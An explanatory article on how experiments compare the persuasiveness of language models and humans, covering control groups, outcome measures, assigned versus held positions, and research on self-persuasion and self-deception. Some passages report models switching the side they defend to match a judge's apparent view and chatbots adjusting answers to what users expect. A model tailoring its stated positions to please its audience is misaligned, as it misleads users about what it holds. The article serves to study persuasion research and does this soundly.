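# Language models and humans as persuaders in open-ended conversation

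## What a persuasion experiment measures

Researchers who study persuasion by language models want to know whether a model or a human changes a person's mind more in conversation, and whether it matters that the speaker believes what they argue. A language model is a program that is trained on very large amounts of text and produces new text; chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. In a typical experiment, a volunteer exchanges typed messages for several minutes with a partner who argues for a position, such as a higher tax on sugary drinks. The partner, human or model, is called the persuader, and the volunteer is called the persuadee. Persuasion is measured the same way whether the experimenter assigns the persuader's position, the persuader chooses one that looks easy to argue, or the persuader already held it.

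### From the first rating to the second

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) used a full version of the standard design to study opinions on UK policy. Each persuadee read a policy stance and rated their agreement with it on three items, each scored from 0 to 100, which were averaged. A web application then randomly assigned them an AI persuader, a human persuader or, for the control group, a chatbot that discussed a non-political topic. After the chat, the persuadee answered the same items again. The human persuaders were logged in at the same time as the models, so each new persuadee could be assigned to either.

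Persuadees are assigned to partners at random so that the groups are alike. If they picked their own partners, people who enjoy talking to computers might all choose the model, and they might also be easier to convince. Dropout can still make the groups differ, because persuadees who find one kind of partner tedious may leave before the second rating. The dropout rate differed between conditions in two of the four studies by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, so they recalculated the comparison under unfavourable assumptions about who had left.

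An invented example shows the arithmetic. The persuaded group starts with a mean agreement of 40 and ends at 55. The control group starts at 40 and ends at 42. The persuaded group has moved by 15 points, but the persuasive effect is

(55 − 40) − (42 − 40) = 13 points.

The raw change of 15 points overstates the effect because two of those points would have come without any argument. People reconsider a question simply because someone has asked it, and a person who carelessly set the slider unusually low will probably give a more ordinary rating next time. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, these things affect both groups about equally. If the control group had instead fallen from 40 to 35, the effect would be 20 points, and the raw change would understate it.

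*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, compares only the second ratings, 55 against 42 in the example. This gives the same answer if the groups' first ratings are equal. In real groups they are never exactly equal, so the study of expert persuaders also adjusts for the first rating. It adjusts for the individual persuader too, because one debater may hold twenty conversations, and these carry less information than twenty conversations with different debaters.

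If a human persuader's group moves from 40 to 48, the human's effect is 6 points, and the model leads by 7. The lead would also be 7 without a control group, because the control group's two-point rise is subtracted from both effects. But how many times more persuasive the model is does depend on the control group. The ratio is about 2.2 with it (13 divided by 6) and about 1.9 without it (15 divided by 8). Without a control group, it would also be impossible to tell whether a persuader whose group rose by two points had persuaded anyone.

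The control group's activity determines which influences the subtraction removes. An active control is a conversation of a similar kind with no attempt to persuade. *DeliberationBench* (2026), an experiment on how chatbots shift views on policy, had its control group chat with the model about travel. Six of its twelve topics concerned dealings between people and chatbots, and a pleasant chat might by itself make someone think better of chatbots. The control removes that effect, but not the effect of thinking about the policy for ten minutes, which the control group never did. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversation, had control participants record their own views on the issue aloud, so that the comparison separates the model's contribution from that of deliberation alone. The same study measured the opinion of interest with a single item, alongside two distractor items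 on social media and climate change, to make participants less likely to cling to their first answer.

Some problems remain whichever of these subtractions is used. A persuadee who has just heard ten minutes of argument for a sugar tax can guess which way the researcher expects the rating to go, and may move it that way. Someone who starts at 95 can rise by only 5 points, however good the argument. The average also doesn't show how the change is distributed. An average of 13 points can mean that every persuadee moved by 13, or that one in four moved by 52 and the rest didn't move. Finally, the second rating usually comes straight after the conversation, so researchers have to ask again later to learn whether a change lasts. *The levers of political persuasion* did so after one month and the study of experts after five to ten months, and both found that much of the initial effect had gone.

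### Other ways of keeping score

Persuasion experiments measure several kinds of outcome besides points on a 0–100 scale. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled seven studies that compared models with humans and found six kinds of outcome, from support for a policy to compliance with a request. The weakest is perceived message effectiveness, where people judge how convincing a message is. Such judgements may overstate real influence, and they used them only where a study offered nothing closer to a change of belief or behaviour. To combine the results, they divided each difference between model and human by the spread of the scores. A 7-point lead on a scale where scores typically spread by 28 points becomes 0.25. This puts the results on one scale, but a difference of 0.25 in policy support still doesn't mean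 the same thing as a difference of 0.25 in perceived effectiveness.

**Odds of higher agreement.** In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had people debate either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. Each participant rated their agreement with a proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. The researchers subtracted the ratings of those told to argue in favour from 6, so that a higher number always meant more agreement with the opponent. They then estimated how much each kind of opponent raised the odds of a higher final rating compared with debates between two people, adjusting for the first rating.

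Odds are the number of people who reach a level divided by the number who do not. If 40 persuadees in 100 end at 4 or above, the odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. Raising those odds by 50 per cent makes them 1, or 50 persuadees in 100, which is ten more people. From a starting point of 5 in 100, the same increase would add only about two. The method suits a five-step scale because it does not assume that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 3 to 4. But the baseline in this experiment was a debate with a human, and no group went without a debate, so the odds rank the persuaders without showing how far or in which direction any of them moved people.

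One measure of persuasion is the share of answers that change. In *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, Havin and Kleinman (2025) asked Israeli participants five yes-or-no questions on public policy, let them discuss the questions with a person or a bot, and counted how many answers had changed afterwards. This count is easy to understand, but it leaves out persuadees who went from certain to doubtful without switching, and it includes people who were wavering and would have answered differently on another day. The study had no untreated group from which to estimate how many people were wavering in this way. The count also combines changes toward the partner's view with changes away from it. Havin and Kleinman could partly separate the two by noting whether the partners had agreed at the start. Because there were only two possible answers, a persuadee who disagreed with the partner and then switched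 must have moved to the partner's initial view, and one who agreed and then switched must have moved away from it.

**Compliance.** In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a quiz with two options per question while a persuader tried to steer them to one option, sometimes the right one and sometimes the wrong one. Compliance is the share of questions on which the quiz taker gave the answer the persuader wanted. It has to be compared with the results of a group that took the quiz alone and got 70.2 per cent of the answers right. A persuader arguing for correct answers would score about 70 per cent by keeping silent, and one arguing for wrong answers about 30. If compliance were 85 per cent for correct answers and 45 per cent for wrong ones, the persuader would have added about 15 points in both cases.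 Since the questions have checkable answers and the quiz takers earned money for accuracy, this measure is good evidence on who can inform or mislead. It is poorer evidence on persuasion about politics or morals, where people have commitments to defend and are not paid for being right.

**Wins.** In competitive debating, judges or an audience decide who won, and nobody need ask the opponent anything. A debater can therefore win without changing the opponent's mind. Salvi and colleagues, who questioned the debaters themselves, found that in three of their four opponent conditions, participants' opinions tended to harden towards the side they had been told to argue. This affects how to interpret the study's odds, because if participants move away from every opponent, the "more persuasive" opponent may be the one they move away from less. A win is also relative, since one side gets it even if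 no listener has changed their mind. Some debates take a vote before and after and give the win to the side that gained more, which is closer to the standard design but still lacks a control group.

**Money and signatures.** In their last study, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave each persuadee a £1 bonus and recorded how much of it went to the charity Save the Children. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured donations and counted signatures on real petitions, which required a name and an email address. People are less likely to donate or sign a petition out of politeness than to give a friendlier rating. However, these actions have no baseline measurement, so their effect can only be estimated by comparison with a control group. A donation also doesn't show that the donor changed their mind, since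 someone who already admired the charity may only have needed prompting to give.

The petition study suggests that this distinction matters. Attitudes changed mostly among people who did not yet support the cause, while behaviour changed mostly among people who already did. The conditions that shifted attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, either across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in one experiment or across the eight strategies in another. With so few conditions, the lack of a correlation is not strong evidence by itself. But supplying information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst of the eight for getting signatures, which is hard to reconcile with using a rating as a proxy for an action. The actions required little commitment, and neither experiment shows what would happen with a large donation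 or a vote.

### Blinding, preregistration and confidence intervals

Blinding means keeping participants from knowing which condition they are in, so that their feelings about machines do not affect their answers. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues did not tell persuadees what kind of partner they had, while Havin and Kleinman told them in advance because they feared that people would discover the bot halfway through and lose interest. Participants can also work it out without being told, as in the GPT-4 debates, where they recognised the model about three times in four.

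A preregistration is a dated plan of a study and its analysis, filed before the data are collected, so that readers can tell planned tests from those the researchers thought of after seeing the results. Researchers sometimes change their plans, and Salvi and colleagues listed their departures from theirs, including a condition they had meant to run only on some topics.

A 95 per cent confidence interval is a range around an estimate, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the experiment. For the invented effect of 13 points, an interval from 10 to 16 would leave little doubt that persuasion occurred, whereas one from −1 to 27 would be compatible with no persuasion.

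### What makes a conversation open-ended

An open-ended conversation is a live exchange in which the speakers choose their own words and direction. Experimenters can fix the order of turns, the length of messages, the topic and when to stop, or leave these to the speakers, but they rarely leave all four open. In the three designs below, the speakers composed their own messages, but the other constraints varied.

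| Study | Turns | Message length | Topic | Who ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Timed opening, rebuttal and conclusion | For people, what they can type in three or four minutes; for GPT-4, one or two sentences a stage | One proposition, drawn at random | The clock |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, expert persuaders | Strict alternation, 2 to 10 turns | Free, except for one deliberately restricted AI condition | One of ten policy stances in the attitude studies | The persuadee, from the second turn on, or the turn limit |
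| Havin and Kleinman, live chats | Free, with several messages in a row allowed | Free | Five set questions, all of which the pair had to cover | The two speakers |

A study that changes two of these freedoms together cannot show which one mattered. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) had one group of persuadees discuss given propositions for exactly four turns and another discuss propositions of their own choosing for two to ten. If the second group had changed their beliefs more, the reason could have been the topic or the extra turns. When people are free to stop, a persuader who keeps them interested also gets more time to argue, so the persuasive effect includes the skill of holding attention.

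Small rules of the chat window can also matter. In the study of expert persuaders, nobody could paste text, and the humans could not type while they waited for a reply. These rules kept AI-written text out of the human messages, but the researchers acknowledge that the rules may also have slowed the human persuaders compared with settings where people can paste prepared answers.

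## Assigned, chosen and personally held positions

An assigned position is one the experimenter gives the persuader, a chosen position is one the persuader picks, and a held position is one the persuader believed before the experiment began. These labels can overlap. If someone who has wanted a sugar tax for years is assigned to argue for it, the position is both assigned and held. Unless the researchers asked about views beforehand, they can't tell from their data whether a persuader assigned to that side supports the tax or thinks it is a mistake.

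It is unclear whether a language model believes anything. The nearest equivalent to a held position is its default position, the answer it tends to give when nobody assigns it a side.

Persuaders may choose a position without believing it. In their study of expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues let elite debaters vote on the policy stances they expected to argue most persuasively, then assigned the same stances to the other human groups and the models. Debaters who were outvoted also had to argue for the stances the majority chose.

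The side a model chooses to defend can depend on its audience. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four language models which side of a subjective question, such as a moral dilemma, they preferred to defend before a judge. The models rarely departed from their default positions when they had no description of the judge, but often switched to the judge's side when a description suggested that the judge held the opposite view.

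### The case for assigning positions

Assigning positions separates the persuader's skill from the merits of the position. If humans argued for longer school holidays and a model argued for higher parking charges, the humans might be more persuasive only because longer holidays are more popular. When all persuaders draw positions at random from the same list, humans and models get about the same mix of easy and hard ones.

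Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, studied assigned positions in political debate. They recruited 13 computer science undergraduates who agreed to argue from both left-wing and right-wing perspectives, and gave the models the same two roles. Outside raters then compared excerpts from different debates. In each comparison, the speakers being judged argued for the same political side, so neither could win just because the rater preferred that side. The researchers also switched off the models' content filters, since a model that refuses an assigned position can't take part in the comparison.

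The merits of a position can strongly affect how persuasive it is. In part of their experiment, Carro and colleagues had their models argue both sides of each question, because some stances may be easier to defend. The judge, also a language model, tended to pick the same answer each time a question came up, with agreement between 78 and 86 per cent depending on the format. Which model was arguing, and how, made little difference. The researchers suspected that the judge's prior leanings played a large part. Human listeners may be more flexible, but if the question matters this much, we would learn little about skill from an experiment that gave the popular answers mostly to one kind of persuader.

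Assigning sides at random also made it easier for Salvi and colleagues to pair debaters in real time, because they did not have to find two people who disagreed about the same question at the same moment.

People also often argue for someone else's position outside the laboratory. Lawyers, press officers and fundraisers do it for a living, and a company or campaign that deploys a chatbot decides what the chatbot will argue for. The result under assigned positions is therefore close to what a campaign manager needs to know when choosing between paid staff and a model.

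People may also come to believe what they have to argue. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied international debating competitions that randomly assign experienced debaters to one side of a topical motion. The debaters' factual beliefs and confidence shifted in favour of their assigned side. The shifts were smaller than in laboratory studies, but they persisted after a one-hour exchange of arguments and despite a tenfold increase in the reward for accurate answers. A persuader who rejects an assigned position at first may therefore reject it less by the time the conversation starts, which would reduce the disadvantage of assigning it.

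### The case against it

People whose side comes from a coin toss often end up arguing against their own view. The average for the human group then mixes persuaders who hold their position with persuaders who don't:

observed human effect = p·h + (1 − p)·a

Here p is the share of persuaders who hold the position they received, h is their persuasive effect, and a is the effect of the rest. Take an invented case in which h is 8 points, a is 4 and the model's effect is 7. If half the persuaders hold their assigned position, the humans score

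0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 4 = 6 points.

Human persuaders as a whole lost to the model by one point, but those who believed what they were arguing beat it by one. Humans would tie with the model only if three in four of them believed the position they argued.

Assignment lowers the human average by (1 − p)(h − a), which is 2 points here. Recruiting more persuaders would narrow the confidence interval around 6 but wouldn't recover those 2 points. If people argue equally well whether or not they believe their position, h equals a and assignment doesn't lower the average. The objection therefore holds only if people persuade better when they believe what they argue, which is an empirical question.

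The average alone does not determine h. Suppose that p is 0.5, that belief never makes a persuader less effective, and that non-believers do not have a negative effect. Then h could range from 6, if a is also 6, to 12, if a is 0. A model with an effect of 7 might beat sincere humans or lose to them, but a model with an effect of 13 would beat them. The objection is therefore serious when the model's lead over the human average is narrow, and much weaker when it is wide.

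The model's 7 points may also be an average. The model might score 9 when it argues for its default positions and 5 when it argues against them. Sincere humans, at 8, would then seem less persuasive than the model at 9, so it would be unfair to correct only the human figure.

An experiment that assigns positions to humans and models with identical instructions may still give the humans a harder task. A nurse who has to argue against higher nursing pay can't use most of what she knows and may not try very hard. A model given the same instruction can still use the general knowledge it would use to argue the other side.

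The persuadee may also respond differently to someone who is only playing a role. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth says that a person who truly disagrees stimulates the other's thinking, and that nobody can properly argue with someone who is pretending. She is discussing group decisions, where members often know who is playing a role. In an anonymous chat the persuadee may not know, although a half-hearted argument could reveal it.

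Most people who argue with friends or strangers online chose to have the argument. Average persuasiveness across a group that includes many reluctant persuaders is therefore the wrong basis for predicting what happens when a model joins such a discussion. It is still the right average for a campaign manager, who needs to know how well people argue for whatever position the campaign gives them.

### When people speak for themselves

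Letting people argue for what they believe avoids reluctant persuaders, but it gives researchers less control than assigning positions does.

People who can choose a subject tend to choose one they know and care about. Suppose the nurse now argues for higher nursing pay and moves her listeners by 10 points. She believes in the position, but she also has years of experience, has probably heard the usual objections, and wanted to have this conversation. Any of these could explain her success. Someone who agrees with her but knows nothing about hospitals might do no better than a person who was randomly assigned the position.

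When people argue for positions they hold, the effect of the position cannot be separated from the effect of the speaker. If nurses argue for higher nursing pay and landlords argue against rent control, the nurses may score higher because they are better persuaders or because their cause is more popular. Giving a model the same positions would put it on equal terms with the humans, but the model's positions would then be assigned. Havin and Kleinman, for example, let their human participants speak for themselves and gave their chatbot randomly drawn opinions, so they compared people arguing for held positions with a model arguing for assigned ones.

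When both people are sincere, either may change their mind. Suppose Anna starts at 20 on the sugar tax and Ben at 80, and after talking they are at 35 and 70. Researchers have to question both to measure these changes, which are not independent because they come from the same conversation. Ben may also have conceded halfway through that the tax should cover only soft drinks. He was then arguing for a milder position than the one he started with, so it is unclear which of the two positions Anna's change should count towards. An assigned persuader can be told not to concede, but a sincere one who never does may be a poor conversation partner. A model's position can also shift during a conversation. Havin and Kleinman note that chatbots tend to adjust their answers to what users expect, and they leave open how their bot's opinion developed during the conversations.

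If two participants already agree, there is nobody to persuade. When 80 per cent of people support a policy and researchers pair them at random, only 32 per cent of pairs will disagree about it (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). Even when opinion is evenly divided, only half of pairs will disagree. Two supporters may still become more enthusiastic after talking, which can look like persuasion on a 0–100 scale even though neither has won the other over.

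A comparison between human and model persuaders can be distorted if one group disagrees with its partners more often than the other. Suppose that 30 per cent of people who disagree with their partner switch sides, whether the partner is a human or a model, and that people who agree never switch. If human pairs disagree half the time, 15 per cent of their answers will change. If the experimenter always assigns the model the view opposite to the persuadee's, 30 per cent will change. The model will look twice as persuasive only because it had twice as many opportunities to change someone's mind. Researchers can avoid this by comparing only the conversations that began in disagreement, though they must then discard the rest.

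### When the persuadee gets a side

Experimenters sometimes assign the persuadee a side too, as in the GPT-4 debates. This creates a separate problem, because people who defend a position can persuade themselves of it, as the debating competitions suggest.

Suppose a persuadee has to argue against the sugar tax. Making that case moves her 6 points away from the tax, while a model's arguments move her 8 points towards it, so the measured change is 2 points. If a human opponent's arguments move her 5 points towards the tax, the measured change is −1, and his arguments seem to have backfired even though they did persuade her. The model's 3-point lead is still measured correctly, provided that arguing her own side moves her by the same amount against both opponents. That may not hold if, for example, one opponent's long messages leave her less time to write. The study of expert persuaders avoids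 this problem because its persuadees had no side to defend.

Researchers can also assign the persuadee's values. In one experiment in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), researchers gave human participants values to use in place of their own and paid them for picking the best option by those values, so the researchers knew which considerations ought to sway each participant. But someone playing a role has no conviction to give up, so the result is better evidence about finding out what a person wants and appealing to it than about changing a mind.

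Nearly every experiment also assigns the person being persuaded to a conversation. In *When Audiences Can Tune Out*, Srinivasan (2025) points out that studies of political messages usually require participants to view them, and that the messages may affect people who choose to watch differently. Similarly, someone whom a canvasser could persuade in a paid study may decline to talk when the canvasser comes to the door.

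### Crossing belief with the type of persuader

To find out what sincerity contributes, researchers can keep random assignment and record what each persuader believes. They would ask human persuaders for their views before revealing the topic of the conversation, preferably among unrelated questions so that nobody guesses the purpose. Then they would randomly assign each persuader a position that matches or opposes their view. They would establish the models' default positions in advance and randomly assign them matching or opposing positions in the same way. Persuadees would have no assigned side to defend and would start out disagreeing with the position they were about to hear.

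The table shows invented results for the sugar tax. Each number is the persuasive effect, in points, towards whichever position the persuader argued.

| Persuader | Argues for the tax | Argues against the tax |
|---|---|---|
| Humans who favour the tax | 10 | 2 |
| Humans who oppose the tax | 6 | 6 |
| Model whose default favours the tax | 9 | 5 |

If the groups are of equal size, the humans average 8 points when they argue for what they believe (10 and 6) and 4 when they argue against it (2 and 6), which are the values of h and a from the earlier example. But they also average 8 when they argue for the tax and 4 when they argue against it, so the pro-tax position is 4 points easier to argue.

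The model also does 4 points better when it argues for its default position. The humans' results show that this whole difference could arise because that position is easier to argue, rather than because the model is "sincere" about it. Sincere humans beat the model on both sides of the question, by 10 points to 9 on the model's default side and by 6 to 5 on the other, although their average of 8 across both sides is lower than the model's 9 on its default.

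This design is easier to use with humans than with models. People disagree about the sugar tax, so researchers can have both people who hold a position and people who don't argue for it, then compare the two groups. A single model usually has only one default position on a question, so researchers need either several models with different defaults or human results on the same positions. If they use human results, they have to assume that a position that is easy to argue for helps humans and models equally.

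Existing experiments contain parts of this design. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey studied 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Some groups agreed at the start and others were genuinely divided. Some groups of each kind also had a devil's advocate, a member told to argue the opposing case. The experiment measured whether groups looked for information in a biased way, but did not measure persuasion.

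Carro and colleagues did something similar with models. In one part of their experiment, a single model tried to persuade the judge, arguing sometimes for a position it had chosen and sometimes for one it had been assigned. Either kind could match the model's default position or differ from it. The models won more often when the position matched their default. However, the judge may have shared many of these defaults, so the models may have been arguing for what it already favoured. The judge's consistent answers make this a serious possibility. Repeating the test with people whose views were measured beforehand would help to settle the question.

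A study could also add a group of persuaders who choose their own side. Gaines and Kuklinski (2011), in *Experimental Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Related to Self‐Selection*, proposed adding a group that chooses its own treatment to ordinary experiments, to estimate separate effects for people who would choose a treatment and people who would not. *The Identification Power of Combining Experimental and Observational Data* (2025) uses the term "doubly randomised preference trial" for a study with treatment, control and self-selection groups.

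DiTraglia, McIntosh and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing*, used the method with about 4,500 pawnshop clients in Mexico City. One group had to repay in monthly instalments, another had the usual flexible loan, and a third could choose between them. Only 11 per cent of the third group chose instalments, so on average it differed from the flexible group only because of those people. Dividing the average difference between these two groups by 0.11 gives the average effect on the people who chose instalments. For example, a difference of 1.1 points would mean an effect of 10 points on them.

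Instalments also reduced borrowing costs for people who would not have chosen them, and the researchers found no evidence that those who chose them saved more. Borrowing is very different from arguing, but the result is a reason not to assume that people choose what works best for them. Persuaders may likewise pick the causes they care about most but argue just as well for others.

The calculation assumes that instalments work the same way whether or not the borrower chose them. The same assumption about persuaders is doubtful, because someone who picked a side may try harder than someone who was assigned it. If the researchers had first asked everyone about their views and preferred sides, they could check this by comparing people who wanted a position and picked it with people who wanted the same position and were randomly assigned it.

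The estimates can also be very imprecise. *Gaines and Kuklinski (2011) Estimators for Hybrid Experiments*, the documentation of a software package for this method, includes an example about Republicans' ratings of Barack Obama. The estimated effect is −5.55 points on average, −9.45 for people who would have selected the treatment and −3.45 for the others. Under the mixture formula, these estimates imply that about 35 per cent would have selected it (0.35 × −9.45 + 0.65 × −3.45 = −5.55). But the standard error for the people who would have selected it is 13.1 points, and none of the three effects is statistically distinguishable from zero.

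The crossed design also needs many conversations. To learn whether belief helps humans more than a matching default helps models, researchers have to compare two differences, each estimated from half the data. With groups of equal size, this takes about four times as many conversations as detecting an equally large overall difference between humans and models.

If sincere persuaders did better, it could be because they made better arguments or because listeners noticed their sincerity. An experiment described in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) kept the arguments fixed to separate these explanations. Participants discussed how much compensation to award in a case and read a dissenting opinion. Some learned that it was the dissenter's true view, and others that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. Both groups read the same text, so any difference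 in their responses had to come from what they believed about its source. A live conversation can't be held fixed, but researchers could show its transcript to new readers with different descriptions of the persuader.

Even the full design randomises only whether a position matches a belief the persuader already has, not the belief itself. People who have favoured a sugar tax for years will usually know more arguments for it than against it. Giving all persuaders the same briefing on both sides would reduce this difference, but it would also remove part of what people bring to a conversation when they speak for themselves.

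## Whether people persuade better when they believe what they argue

Assigning positions puts human persuaders at a disadvantage only if people argue better for what they believe. Few researchers have tested this directly, but more have studied whether arguing for a position makes people believe it and whether confident people are more convincing. Both lines of research help show how much assigning positions reduces persuasiveness.

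### What an assignment does to the persuader's beliefs

Schwardmann and colleagues surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four tournaments, on 19 motions. Debaters learned their side by random draw and had only 15 minutes to prepare. They filled in one survey before they knew the motions, another just before each debate and a third just after it. They could not research the topic while preparing, so what they believed by the second survey came from thinking up a case, alone or with a teammate.

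To measure factual beliefs, the researchers chose statements that would help one side and asked debaters how likely each was to be true. For a motion to regret the introduction of free movement in the EU, the statement was that more than 35 per cent of UK respondents in a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area, Europe's passport-free travel zone, had more disadvantages than advantages for their country.

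Debaters might give the convenient answer out of loyalty to their side, so the researchers paid them for accuracy. The chance of winning a cash prize was

1 − (R − r/100)²

where r is the probability the debater stated, from 0 to 100, and R is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. A debater who privately thinks the chances are even wins with probability 0.75 if she says so. If she says 70 because that suits her case, she wins with probability 0.91 when the statement is true and 0.51 when it is false, which averages 0.71. Exaggerating therefore costs her money.

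To measure confidence, debaters estimated the probability that the side proposing the motion would win most of the debates in other rooms. The estimate excluded their own debate to separate confidence in the case from confidence in themselves. Finally, they chose one of nine ways to split up to 10 euros between a neutral charity and one whose cause matched a side of the motion.

Before debaters knew the motions, the two sides held the same factual beliefs on average. After preparation, debaters proposing the motion rated factual claims that favoured it 7.2 points more likely to be true than those opposing it. They also thought the proposing side was 5.9 points more likely to win other debates on the motion. Each gap is about a quarter of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers spread. The two sides' donations differed by only a tenth of the step from one possible split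 of the money to the next, which could easily be chance.

Schwardmann and colleagues reported in a 2019 version, based on the first two tournaments, that debaters gave more to charities on their own side. In the two later tournaments, held online, debaters showed no such shift before the debates. The researchers suspect that debaters rushed the donation question, which was the last and most complicated in the survey. A small gap of a fifth of a step appeared after the debates.

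The 7.2 points are the gap between the two sides, so a typical debater moved only about half as far. Adjudicators at the online tournaments, who had no side to argue, answered the same questions and averaged 54.6, between the opposing debaters' 51.5 and the proposing debaters' 60.5. A debater who moves by four or five points becomes slightly more sympathetic to the case, but if she started out thinking its main factual claim was probably false, she most likely still thinks so.

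Debaters' factual beliefs depended less on their politics than on the side they were randomly assigned. Those whose left- or right-wing leanings matched the motion rated facts favourable to it 4.6 points more likely than other debaters did. Politics mattered more for donations, where political agreement was associated with a difference of 0.38 of a step, compared with 0.10 for the assigned side. People may adopt convenient facts more readily than they change what they are willing to pay for, so a person assigned to argue against her own values may come to accept some of the other side's facts and still dislike its goals. However, the debaters were mostly liberal, and the donation question had problems.

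The shift in factual beliefs lasted at least overnight. On the second day of the online tournaments, the two sides still differed by 4.1 points on the facts behind the motions they had argued. *Online Appendix for "Self-Persuasion"* (2022) reports almost the same gap, 4.0 points, when the one round held that day is excluded. Only 19 per cent of the debaters who guessed at the purpose of the research came close to the main hypothesis, and excluding them made little difference to the results.

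The assigned side had less effect on the factual beliefs of experienced debaters. Those with more than the median years of debating showed a gap of about 4 points, compared with 10 for the rest, but they became just as confident in their side's case. In experiments that recruit experienced debaters, the assigned side will therefore probably affect factual beliefs less than it would with novices.

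Debaters' beliefs shift partly because people who prepare a case look mainly for arguments that support it. On average, debaters thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. Schwardmann and colleagues estimated that this imbalance accounted for 14 per cent of the shift in factual beliefs and 44 per cent of the shift in confidence. The estimate assumes that nothing else influenced both the arguments and the beliefs, which the researchers call a strong assumption.

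### Whether conviction wins debates

These tournaments also come close to the crossed design, because Schwardmann and colleagues asked debaters about facts related to each motion before the draw. Some debaters then drew a side that their answers favoured. The researchers could compare each debater's scores in rounds where her side matched her beliefs with her scores in rounds where it did not, adjusting for the motion. This rules out the possibility that the believers were simply better speakers.

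Debaters scored slightly higher when they agreed with their side. When their earlier beliefs were one standard deviation more favourable to the side they drew, their individual score was 0.028 higher, with a standard error of 0.017. That is a very small difference whether the unit is a point on the ballot, which runs from 60 to 100, or a standard deviation of scores. The result is compatible with no benefit, and the researchers call it only indicative. In *Polarized Speech*, Carnegie Mellon University's account of the study, Kish (2022) reports that Schwardmann still wants to explore whether greater confidence helps people persuade others.

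The tournaments may also understate how much belief affects persuasion elsewhere. The earlier survey asked only one factual question per motion, and a debater's guess about a Eurobarometer result is a poor guide to whether she supports free movement. Every debater wanted to win and had practised arguing both sides. The adjudicators knew that the draw had decided who argued what, so they had no reason to reward a speaker for seeming sincere. An ordinary person told in an experiment to defend a policy she dislikes may try less hard, and these scores cannot show how much that would matter.

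### Confidence and self-deception

The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others better. A person who knows she is exaggerating may hesitate or look nervous, while one who has come to believe the exaggeration has nothing to hide. A competing explanation is that self-persuasion is a by-product of reasoning, which people use mainly to find arguments for their own side. If conviction helps by removing signs of nervousness, it should help little in text conversation, where the reader can't see the writer's face. Extra arguments work just as well in text, but someone who doesn't believe them can use them too.

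Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, tested both parts of Trivers's idea in a Munich laboratory. They gave 288 people an intelligence test in groups of four. Half then learned that they could earn 15 euros by convincing others, in a short face-to-face interview, that they had scored in the top two of their group. Before the interviews, everyone privately estimated the probability that they had done so, and was paid for accuracy. The average estimate was 62.0 per cent among those expecting to persuade someone and 57.8 per cent among the others. That difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers removed one unusually pessimistic participant, but in a second experiment with 400 people, the difference was larger, at 60.8 against 54.4 per cent.

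To test whether confidence helped, the researchers had to change it without changing anything else. They showed each contestant a coloured ball drawn by computer. For someone in the top two, the ball was black with probability 0.75, and for anyone else it was red with probability 0.75. Contestants knew these odds, so a black ball was good news, but the colour was misleading one time in four. Two people who had done equally well could therefore go into their interviews with different levels of confidence purely by chance.

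In the interview, the contestant said in one sentence how likely she was to have been in the top two. The interviewer, who earned money for judging correctly, then estimated the same probability. Among contestants with the same true result, a black ball raised the interviewers' estimates by 5.7 points. The researchers calculated that each extra point of private confidence raised the estimate by 0.32 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.57.

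Some of this could have come from the number the contestant said aloud, since each additional point claimed raised the estimate by about 0.28 points. But when the researchers held the stated number constant, each point of private confidence still added 0.29, so interviewers apparently picked up something from the contestants' manner. Text chat would largely remove the effect of manner. The stated number could still raise estimates, but a persuader who doesn't believe it can also type a high number.

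The self-deception itself had only a small effect on the interviewer's estimate. Expecting to persuade someone raised confidence by 4 points in one experiment and 6 in the other. Each point of confidence added 0.32 points to the estimate, so the total gain was between 1 and 2 points.

In *Strategically delusional*, Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) paid some online workers to judge their own test performance accurately and others to convince a group, in writing, that they had done well. Those expecting to persuade were more likely to overestimate their scores, and when they could look for information about their performance, they searched in ways that tended to bring good news. Soldà and colleagues found that the resulting confidence made people more persuasive in writing, too. In Schwardmann and colleagues' comparison, however, the overconfidence was only 0.65 of an answer on a scale from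 0 to 31, or 0.11 standard deviations, the smallest standardised effect among the laboratory studies.

Both experiments concern claims speakers make about their own performance. Speakers know more about this than listeners do, so listeners are right to treat a speaker's confidence as evidence. A stranger's confidence that a sugar tax would work is much weaker evidence that it would, and the listener may already have an opinion about the tax.

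Smith, Trivers and von Hippel (2017), in *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion*, gave people a persuasive task and measured both how persuasive they were and how selectively they processed information. Schwardmann and colleagues cite the experiment as support for the view that self-deception helps people to persuade, and as evidence that people with a case to make search for information selectively. These two findings are hard to separate, because someone who has looked mostly at favourable material believes the case more and also has more to say for it. Her success therefore does not show that the belief itself made her more persuasive.

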